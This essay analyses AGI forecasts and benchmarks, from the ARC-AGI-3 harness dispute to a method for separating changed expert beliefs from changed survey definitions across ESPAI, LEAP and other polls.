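OpenAI had argued before the launch that the standard harness is unfair. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and drops the oldest messages once the history passes 175,000 characters. The model then has to work out the game again each turn, which human players don't have to do. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, an earlier model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol.

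The foundation defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

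Which score is relevant to AGI depends on what counts as the system. The lower score seems right for the model alone, and the higher one for the model combined with the memory software that customers can also use. But someone who accepts such combinations can't credit only Astra. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

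Whether Astra's 62.7% looks like a failure also depends on the human standard. The foundation says people can solve all the games, but the score depends on how few moves a player needs as well as on solving them, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. This comparison is only suggestive, because Astra's score is for a different set of games and OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure. The result with the adapter is clearer, because on 96% of levels Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level.

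OpenAI presented the 99.9% score in its launch post as reaching the test's ceiling. The foundation calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. People who complain about rising standards might still see this as a clear example, especially as the foundation is already considering what its next test should measure. The foundation also admits that it was wrong to expect people to keep needing fewer moves than AI.

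### An explanation without bad faith

The two sides could also have come to disagree without anyone moving the definition, because a vague target can seem precise until people get close to it. Drivers a hundred miles from a city can agree on roughly how far away it is. When they reach the first suburb, one says they have arrived and another says they have half an hour to go, because they never discussed whether "the city" meant its boundary or its centre.

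Two people who define AGI differently may each come to suspect the other of changing definitions, even if neither has. Suppose machines will meet one person's definition ten years before they meet the other's. When the first date is fifty years away, the two people forecast fifty and sixty years, and the difference is small compared with their uncertainty. When it is two years away, they forecast two and twelve. Once it arrives, one says AGI exists and the other says it is a decade away.

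If either accusation is right, the people accused should have changed their own definitions. But if AGI was vaguely defined all along, people could keep the same definition for years and still come to disagree about whether a machine meets it. Marcus and Agüera y Arcas fit this second explanation well. Marcus still uses the definition he wrote with Legg's and Goertzel's approval, and Agüera y Arcas has treated generality as the test since 2023.

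The explanation also implies that vague definitions should cause more argument than precise ones, which seems to be true in 2026. Hardly anyone claims that machines meet the "every task" definition of HLMI, a claim that a single counterexample would refute. The arguments are about phrases such as "general intelligence" and "a wide range of tasks". If the target is unclear, even people with nothing to sell should disagree. Chen and colleagues are academics who think AGI is here, while Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build it, thinks it isn't.

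The vagueness of the term explains companies' behaviour less well, because it makes it possible to choose between definitions but doesn't explain why a particular company does so. OpenAI has used several definitions, and a business that gains from announcing AGI has a reason to choose whichever one its product meets. Huang's definition, based on a billion-dollar app, is hard to see as an honest attempt to clarify an old idea.

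The definition of AGI was also never as precise as it looked. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the expected wait for AI that could do 99% of paid tasks was twice as long as the wait for 90%. Experts gave very different answers for the two goals when asked about both, but most surveys asked about only one, which hid the ambiguity. A forecaster whose idea of AGI was vague in 2016 and more exact in 2026 might therefore give a different date without deliberately changing the definition or learning anything new about the speed of progress.

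In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, researchers disagreed widely about AGI even though they had read the same definition. Under that definition, a system only had to match a well-trained person across a "wide range" of intellectual tasks, including some that were new to it. Playtech reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so two respondents could agree about what every current system can do and still give different answers.

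People who are given both definitions don't seem to confuse AGI with superintelligence as often as Agüera y Arcas suggests. Only 5.9% of poll respondents said that superintelligence, described in the poll as far surpassing the best human experts in many fields, already exists. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, while 52.4% thought AGI would.

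The 22.3% represents just 23 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen its respondents at random, the true share among AI researchers could easily be from about 14% to 30%. The respondents had all contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, but some of those papers were preprints that had not been peer-reviewed, and neither report of the poll gives a response rate. Only 21.4% of the respondents were from North America, where many of the leading AI companies are based, and 43.7% were from Europe. Cybernews had not asked the same question in an earlier poll, so its figure can't show whether more researchers believe AGI exists now than a year ago.

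## Separating changed beliefs from changed definitions

A reader comparing forecasts from two years can try to work out how much of the difference comes from changes in forecasters' beliefs and how much from changes in the questions pollsters asked.

### Splitting a shift in two

Let T(d, b) be the 50% year for definition d under beliefs b. The beliefs cover everything a forecaster thinks about AI, including how fast it is improving and what still holds it back. The older forecast is T(d₀, b₀) and the newer one is T(d₁, b₁). The shift between them has two parts:

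T(d₁, b₁) − T(d₀, b₀) = [T(d₀, b₁) − T(d₀, b₀)] + [T(d₁, b₁) − T(d₀, b₁)]

Only the beliefs differ within the first pair of brackets, which gives the belief change, and only the definition differs within the second, which gives the definition change. The equation always balances because T(d₀, b₁) is added once and subtracted once. This term is the date that people with the newer beliefs would give for the older definition. It is the hardest to find because usually nobody has asked them for it.

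The ESPAI team has asked, because it puts both of its questions to researchers in every round. Grace and colleagues give these 50% years:

| Definition | 2016 beliefs | 2023 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2138 | 2116 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2047 |

Suppose a magazine reported the FAOL date in 2016 and the HLMI date in 2023, and described both as the year when AI could do all human work. Its readers would see the date fall by 91 years, from 2138 to 2047. The formula splits the fall like this:

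2047 − 2138 = (2116 − 2138) + (2047 − 2116), or −91 = −22 − 69

Only 22 of the 91 years are a belief change. But one could just as well switch the question first, using the HLMI date from 2016, and let the beliefs change afterwards:

2047 − 2138 = (2061 − 2138) + (2047 − 2061), or −91 = −77 − 14

Now the belief change is 14 years. The two results differ because the gap between the questions shrank from 77 years to 69 between the surveys. Neither order is more correct, so it is best to give a range. Researchers came to expect the event 14 to 22 years sooner, and the switch of question accounts for the other 69 to 77 years. (In ESPAI that switch also removes the lead-in questions about particular jobs and adds the assumption of no major disruption, so the words alone may account for less.)

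The result also depends on which probability the magazine quotes. The date for a 10% chance of FAOL was 2036 in the first survey and 2037 in the later one, while the date for HLMI was 2025 and then 2027. The magazine's date would have moved nine years earlier, from 2036 for FAOL to 2027 for HLMI, even though the forecast for each definition moved a year or two later.

In 2016, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, or by about 2025. Seven years later it had not arrived, and they gave it a 10% chance within four years, or by about 2027. The date moved slightly later, but the wait more than halved, so researchers had not simply become more pessimistic about the near future.

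### When the published date moves later

A definition change can also hide a belief change or make it seem to go the other way. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the 2047 of the 2023 ESPAI look like a delay of seven years, so:

7 = belief change + definition change

If changing the definition from "most professions" to "every task" adds more than seven years to a forecast, the experts must have come to expect any given event sooner. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the "every task" definition a very high bar and notes that it isn't limited to intellectual tasks. But nobody has put Müller and Bostrom's question to ESPAI's respondents, so the number of years the new definition adds has to be estimated from other evidence.

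The most useful source is the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in which respondents dated several thresholds. They expected AI to be able to do 50% of paid tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. It is more sensible to apply the gaps between these thresholds to the 2023 forecasts as proportions than as fixed numbers of years. The 2023 forecast for HLMI was 2047, 24 years away, so a milestone half as far off, like the 90% threshold, would come in 2035, and one a fifth as far off, like the 50% threshold, in about 2028. Subtracting the original gaps of 25 and 40 years from 2047 would instead put these milestones in 2022 and 2007, before the 2023 survey took place.

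| If "most professions" was | Its 50% year in 2023 | Definition change | Belief change since 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as far away as "every task" | 2035 | 12 years later | 5 years earlier |
| A fifth as far away | About 2028 | 19 years later | 12 years earlier |

These figures are rough because they apply a ratio from one survey to another group five years later. They also depend on the respondents of 2012–13 and 2023 being comparable, although the earlier group included many AGI enthusiasts. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050, and starting from that date would add ten years to the belief change in each row. Under any of these assumptions, the seven-year delay becomes a shift to earlier dates.

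### The same question in four rounds

When a survey repeats its question, there is no need to estimate the effect of a changed definition, because the definition stays the same, at least in its wording. ESPAI has repeated the HLMI question in all four rounds. The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio, and each wait is the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI minus the survey year.

| Round | HLMI 50% year | Wait for HLMI | Wait for FAOL | Publication venues | Response rate |
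|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 122 years | 2 | 21% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 142 years | 2 | 17% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 93 years | 6 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 74 years | 6 | 10% |

Some articles, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 round. The ESPAI team first published that figure and later changed it to 2060, after what Grace and colleagues describe as small changes to their code and data cleaning.

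The HLMI date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024, for a total of 19 years. ChatGPT came out during those fourteen months. Grace and colleagues tested the 13-year drop among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. If opinion had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in ten thousand surveys. For the drop in the FAOL date, it would be about one in two hundred. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, a group that always gives later dates, also put HLMI closer in 2023 than the combined forecast had in 2022.

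Portfolio describes the change since 2016 as a fall from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year fall are the time that passed between the surveys. Someone who answered "2061" in both 2016 and 2024 would have gone from 45 years to 37 without changing her mind. The forecast date itself moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042.

But nineteen years probably understates the change in belief. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it had not arrived by the team's 2024 survey. As with the Metaculus question, a forecaster who learned only this would have to move her 50% year later, to when the original curve reached 55% (the 10% ruled out plus half of the remaining 90%).

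On the 2016 curve, the probability rises from 10% to 50% over 36 years, a little over one percentage point a year. Another five points would take at least four or five years, which puts the no-news forecast at about 2066. Relative to that forecast, the researchers of 2024 had moved their date by about 24 years.

Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those in the 2016 survey and find that the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved later. The dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. If researchers had become more optimistic about AI generally, one would expect most of these dates to have moved earlier too.

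Elapsed time explains part of the difference. In 2016, many of the tasks had 50% years in the 2020s. A respondent in 2023 who thought machines still couldn't fold laundry well enough could hardly keep the 2016 survey's date of 2022, which had already passed. A date of 2061 has far more room to move earlier. Elapsed time explains less about the dates for surgeons, which were still decades away in 2016. Researchers may have raised their estimate of AI's general ability while becoming more aware of how hard physical and practical work is.

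### What repeating the question leaves open

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the exceptions are some new questions and several minor edits to keep the descriptions of narrow tasks accurate. The edits don't affect the forecast date for HLMI, because the central phrase of HLMI's definition is the same in 2016 and 2023.

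Widening the survey from two publication venues to six seems to have made little difference either. In 2023, authors from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues gave HLMI dates only three months apart and FAOL dates about six years apart. Since 58% of respondents had published at one of the original conferences, adding the new venues could explain only about three years of the 48-year drop in the combined FAOL date between 2022 and 2023.

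A change in where respondents come from could matter more. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others did. They made up about 39% of the respondents to the HLMI question whose region Grace and colleagues report. Their share of the 2016 sample was about a quarter, judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures for the people they later tried to recontact.

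If everyone's opinions had stayed the same, this shift in the sample would still have brought the combined date closer. An increase of 14 percentage points in a group whose date is 11 years earlier moves the average by about a year and a half. In 2016 the gap between Asian and North American graduates was 44 years, and with a gap that large the effect would be about six years. Somewhere between a tenth and two fifths of the 14-year drop between 2016 and 2023 could therefore come from who answered. (The calculation treats the combined date as a simple average, which it isn't.)

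The surveys are probably missing a growing share of company staff. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who did not. According to Portfolio, the team thinks that the 2024 round also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which are publishing less at the venues it draws on. If the missing share were constant, each date would be off by a similar amount and the trend would be about right, but a growing share distorts the trend too.

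The direction of this distortion depends on the missing people's views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. If company staff also expect HLMI sooner, their absence makes the dates from later surveys too late and hides some of the change in belief. The effect is probably small. If such staff fell from 10% of the sample to 5% and gave dates 15 years earlier than everyone else, the combined date would move by less than a year.

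In the 2024 round, the team received 2,052 responses but analysed only 1,580, because nearly a quarter came from people it had invited by mistake. If similar people remained in the earlier samples, comparing the rounds assumes that those people answered much like everyone else.

Even when the wording and the respondents stay the same, the event being forecast can change. "Every task" means whatever human workers do, which changes over time. In 2016 almost nobody was paid to check a chatbot's answers or supervise a team of AI agents. If people keep inventing new work as machines take over the old, the standard keeps rising. The definition also requires the machines to be "unaided" but doesn't specify whether the workers are. A programmer with an AI assistant is harder to outperform than a programmer was in 2016. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the comparison at workers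 in 2019, and the LEAP panel's definition uses professionals' performance in 2025, but ESPAI's definition doesn't specify a year.

Respondents may also be reading the question more loosely. Someone who uses a language model every day may now think of a "task" as something typed into a chat window, and forget about roofing and childcare. That would bring the HLMI date closer even if the wording stayed the same and beliefs about AI barely changed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the FAOL date, which respondents give after thinking about surgeons and truck drivers, moved 40 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

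### Asking the same people again

Recontacting earlier respondents removes the problem of changing samples, which is serious because experts disagree so much even when they read the same definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 LEAP panel question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If a later survey happened to include fewer people from one end of that range and more from the other, its overall forecast would shift even if nobody had changed their mind.

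For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave usable answers that could be matched to their earlier ones. The recontacted group saw the original "every task" wording, while the researchers in the main sample saw the easier definition based on 90% of tasks. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had recontacted respondents for an AI forecast before.

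The group's combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, so the wait until that year grew from 46 years to 57. With only 49 people in the group, the change was not statistically significant, and a few erratic answers could have produced it. Most ESPAI respondents have not thought deeply about the subject (in 2023 only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive), so some people might give quite different answers even a week apart.

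If the shift was real, it changes the meaning of the main result from 2019, in which the date barely moved (from 2058 to 2060) although the new sample was dating an easier event. Suppose that researchers in general had moved their dates 14 years later, as the recontacted group did. Then the formula gives:

2060 − 2058 = 14 + definition change

If the group's shift was real, researchers had become considerably more pessimistic, but the easier definition hid this by making their forecasts 12 years earlier. If the shift was just noise, beliefs barely moved and the easier definition made almost no difference to the answers. The 49 responses are too few to tell which is right.

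The 2019 respondents were more optimistic than earlier ones about several narrower tasks. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* best-seller moved from 2059 to 2034. Respondents could still have been more pessimistic about HLMI, though the combination would be somewhat odd, because a researcher could be impressed by new language models and still think that the last and hardest tasks were no closer.

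LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it should be better placed to measure changes of mind. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first round for the first time, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The institute's article is titled "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", but the repeated question was about AI's effect on society, not when AGI will arrive. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to become a "technology of the century" by 2040.

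Changes in those answers can't be converted into changes in an AGI date. A panellist might expect larger effects because companies are adopting today's systems faster than she had thought, without changing her date for AGI. The panel's AGI date of 2050 has no earlier figure to compare it with. Asking the same people again, with the professionals of 2025 still as the comparison, would give the best measurement so far of how beliefs change.

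When panellists answer a survey can matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark on 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed. The panellists were forecasting results on that benchmark, so those who answered in the last days may have had better information than the rest.

### Forecasters who revise their own dates

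Unlike a survey average, an individual's forecast can come with an explanation of why the date changed. Ray Kurzweil is the simplest case because he gave the same date, 2029, and the same criterion, the Turing test, in both 1999 and 2018. The wait fell from 30 years to 11 only because 19 years had passed. The written rules of his bet also make the event harder to redefine later.

Ajeya Cotra's revision reflects both a changed belief and a changed definition. Her 2020 report gave about 2050 for transformative AI, and Grace and colleagues list 2040 as the median in her 2022 update. Both forecasts use the same term, but one reason she gave for the earlier date was that she had begun to picture a somewhat lower bar for transformative AI. By her own account, then, part of the ten-year shift comes from the definition. Separating the two parts would require the date she would have given in 2022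 for the bar she had in mind in 2020.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is harder to classify. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, he lowered the task length that he thinks an automated coder requires from three years to one. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that the AI can usually complete. The lower requirement brings the date closer even if AI improves no faster than he expected before. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings:

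log₂(3 ÷ 1) ≈ 1.6

Task length reaches the lower requirement a little over six months sooner if it doubles every four months, and about eleven months sooner if it doubles every seven.

Kokotajlo's revision is a change of belief, although it looks like a change of definition because he now demands less. The AI Futures Project still defines the automated coder by whether a leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than AI coding. The figure of three years was Kokotajlo's estimate of how capable an AI would have to be before a company had that preference. That estimate can be proved wrong, because a company will either reach that point with AI that manages one-year tasks or find that it still needs its programmers.

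The answer would be different for a forecaster who had defined the milestone as "AI that can do three-year tasks". Changing three years to one year would then replace the milestone with an easier one, and no evidence could show that either number was right. A useful test is whether the forecaster could be mistaken about what he changed, in which case it is a belief, or simply chose it, in which case it is part of the definition.

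The same distinction explains some disagreements between forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says that a person can expect HLMI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because he considers benchmark scores a weaker guide to real work than others do. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Mechanize co-founder Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. In the survey it examines, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's AI results about as well as those who expected it later. A forecaster can thus predict every benchmark correctly and still move his HLMI date by many years because he changes his mind about what the benchmarks measure.

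Sometimes a reader can work out the minimum change in a forecaster's beliefs even though the definitions differ. In April 2026 Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2030, and by November he expected a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If he expects the harder milestone by the end of 2027, he should expect the easier one by then too, so his date for the automated coder must have moved earlier by at least two and a half years. This comparison is complicated by the November forecast's assumption of no deliberate slowdown, which the April one may not have made.

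These cases would be easier to sort out if forecasters published their dates the way the blogger Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He separately gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. Adding the two medians puts the use of AI for half of knowledge work at roughly 2044. A reader who later sees "2044" attributed to him can tell that it refers to the use of AI and not to a later date for AGI.

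### Checking a claim that timelines have shortened

A reader who sees a report that experts now expect AGI sooner can check it in the following steps.

1. Find the exact wording of both questions, in the original surveys if possible, and compare them on the share of tasks, the human standard, cost, physical work, whether one system must do everything, whether the system must be in use, and who judges.
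2. Make sure that both figures are of the same kind. A 50% year, a mean year, a date that assumes AGI will arrive this century and the share of experts who chose a particular answer are not comparable.
3. Turn waits into calendar years before subtracting. "Forty-five years away" in 2016 and "18 years away" in 2024 are 2061 and 2042.
4. Look for anyone who asked the older question again, or who had asked the newer one before. Either gives the belief change directly. If both exist, calculate it both ways and report the range.
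5. If nobody repeated a question, work out whether one event includes the other. The table below shows what follows.
6. Compare who answered and how the analysts combined the answers. The same people are better than a similar sample. The same calculation matters too, and anyone can rerun the 2023 ESPAI answers with the open-source code that *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces.
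7. Compare what remains with the effects of question format and sampling, which can easily reach ten or twenty years.

| | The newer date is earlier | The newer date is later |
|---|---|---|
| The newer event is harder | Beliefs moved earlier, by at least the difference (Lifland in 2026) | Could be either (2040 and 2047) |
| The newer event is easier | Could be either | Beliefs moved later, by at least the difference (Zhang's 2060 after 2058) |

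The table's interpretation depends on forecasters paying attention to the wording and on similar people answering both times. Zhang's two-year difference is too small to support a firm conclusion when either assumption may not hold.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is a good test case. Playtech reports that 46.6% of the researchers thought AGI already existed or would within two years, and another 19.4% chose three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected AGI between 2029 and 2031. A headline writer could compare this with the 2023 ESPAI's estimate of 2047 and report that researchers now expected AGI more than fifteen years earlier.

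The claim fails at the first step because the two surveys asked different questions. Cybernews asked about a "wide range" of intellectual tasks, while ESPAI's question covers every task, including manual ones, and requires machines to do them more cheaply than people. Cybernews also counted people who each chose one period, while ESPAI averages probabilities. Nobody had asked researchers Cybernews's question before. Because the Cybernews event is easier, its earlier date is compatible with researchers having become more optimistic, more pessimistic or neither. Cybernews could measure a change in belief by asking the same 103 people the same question next year.
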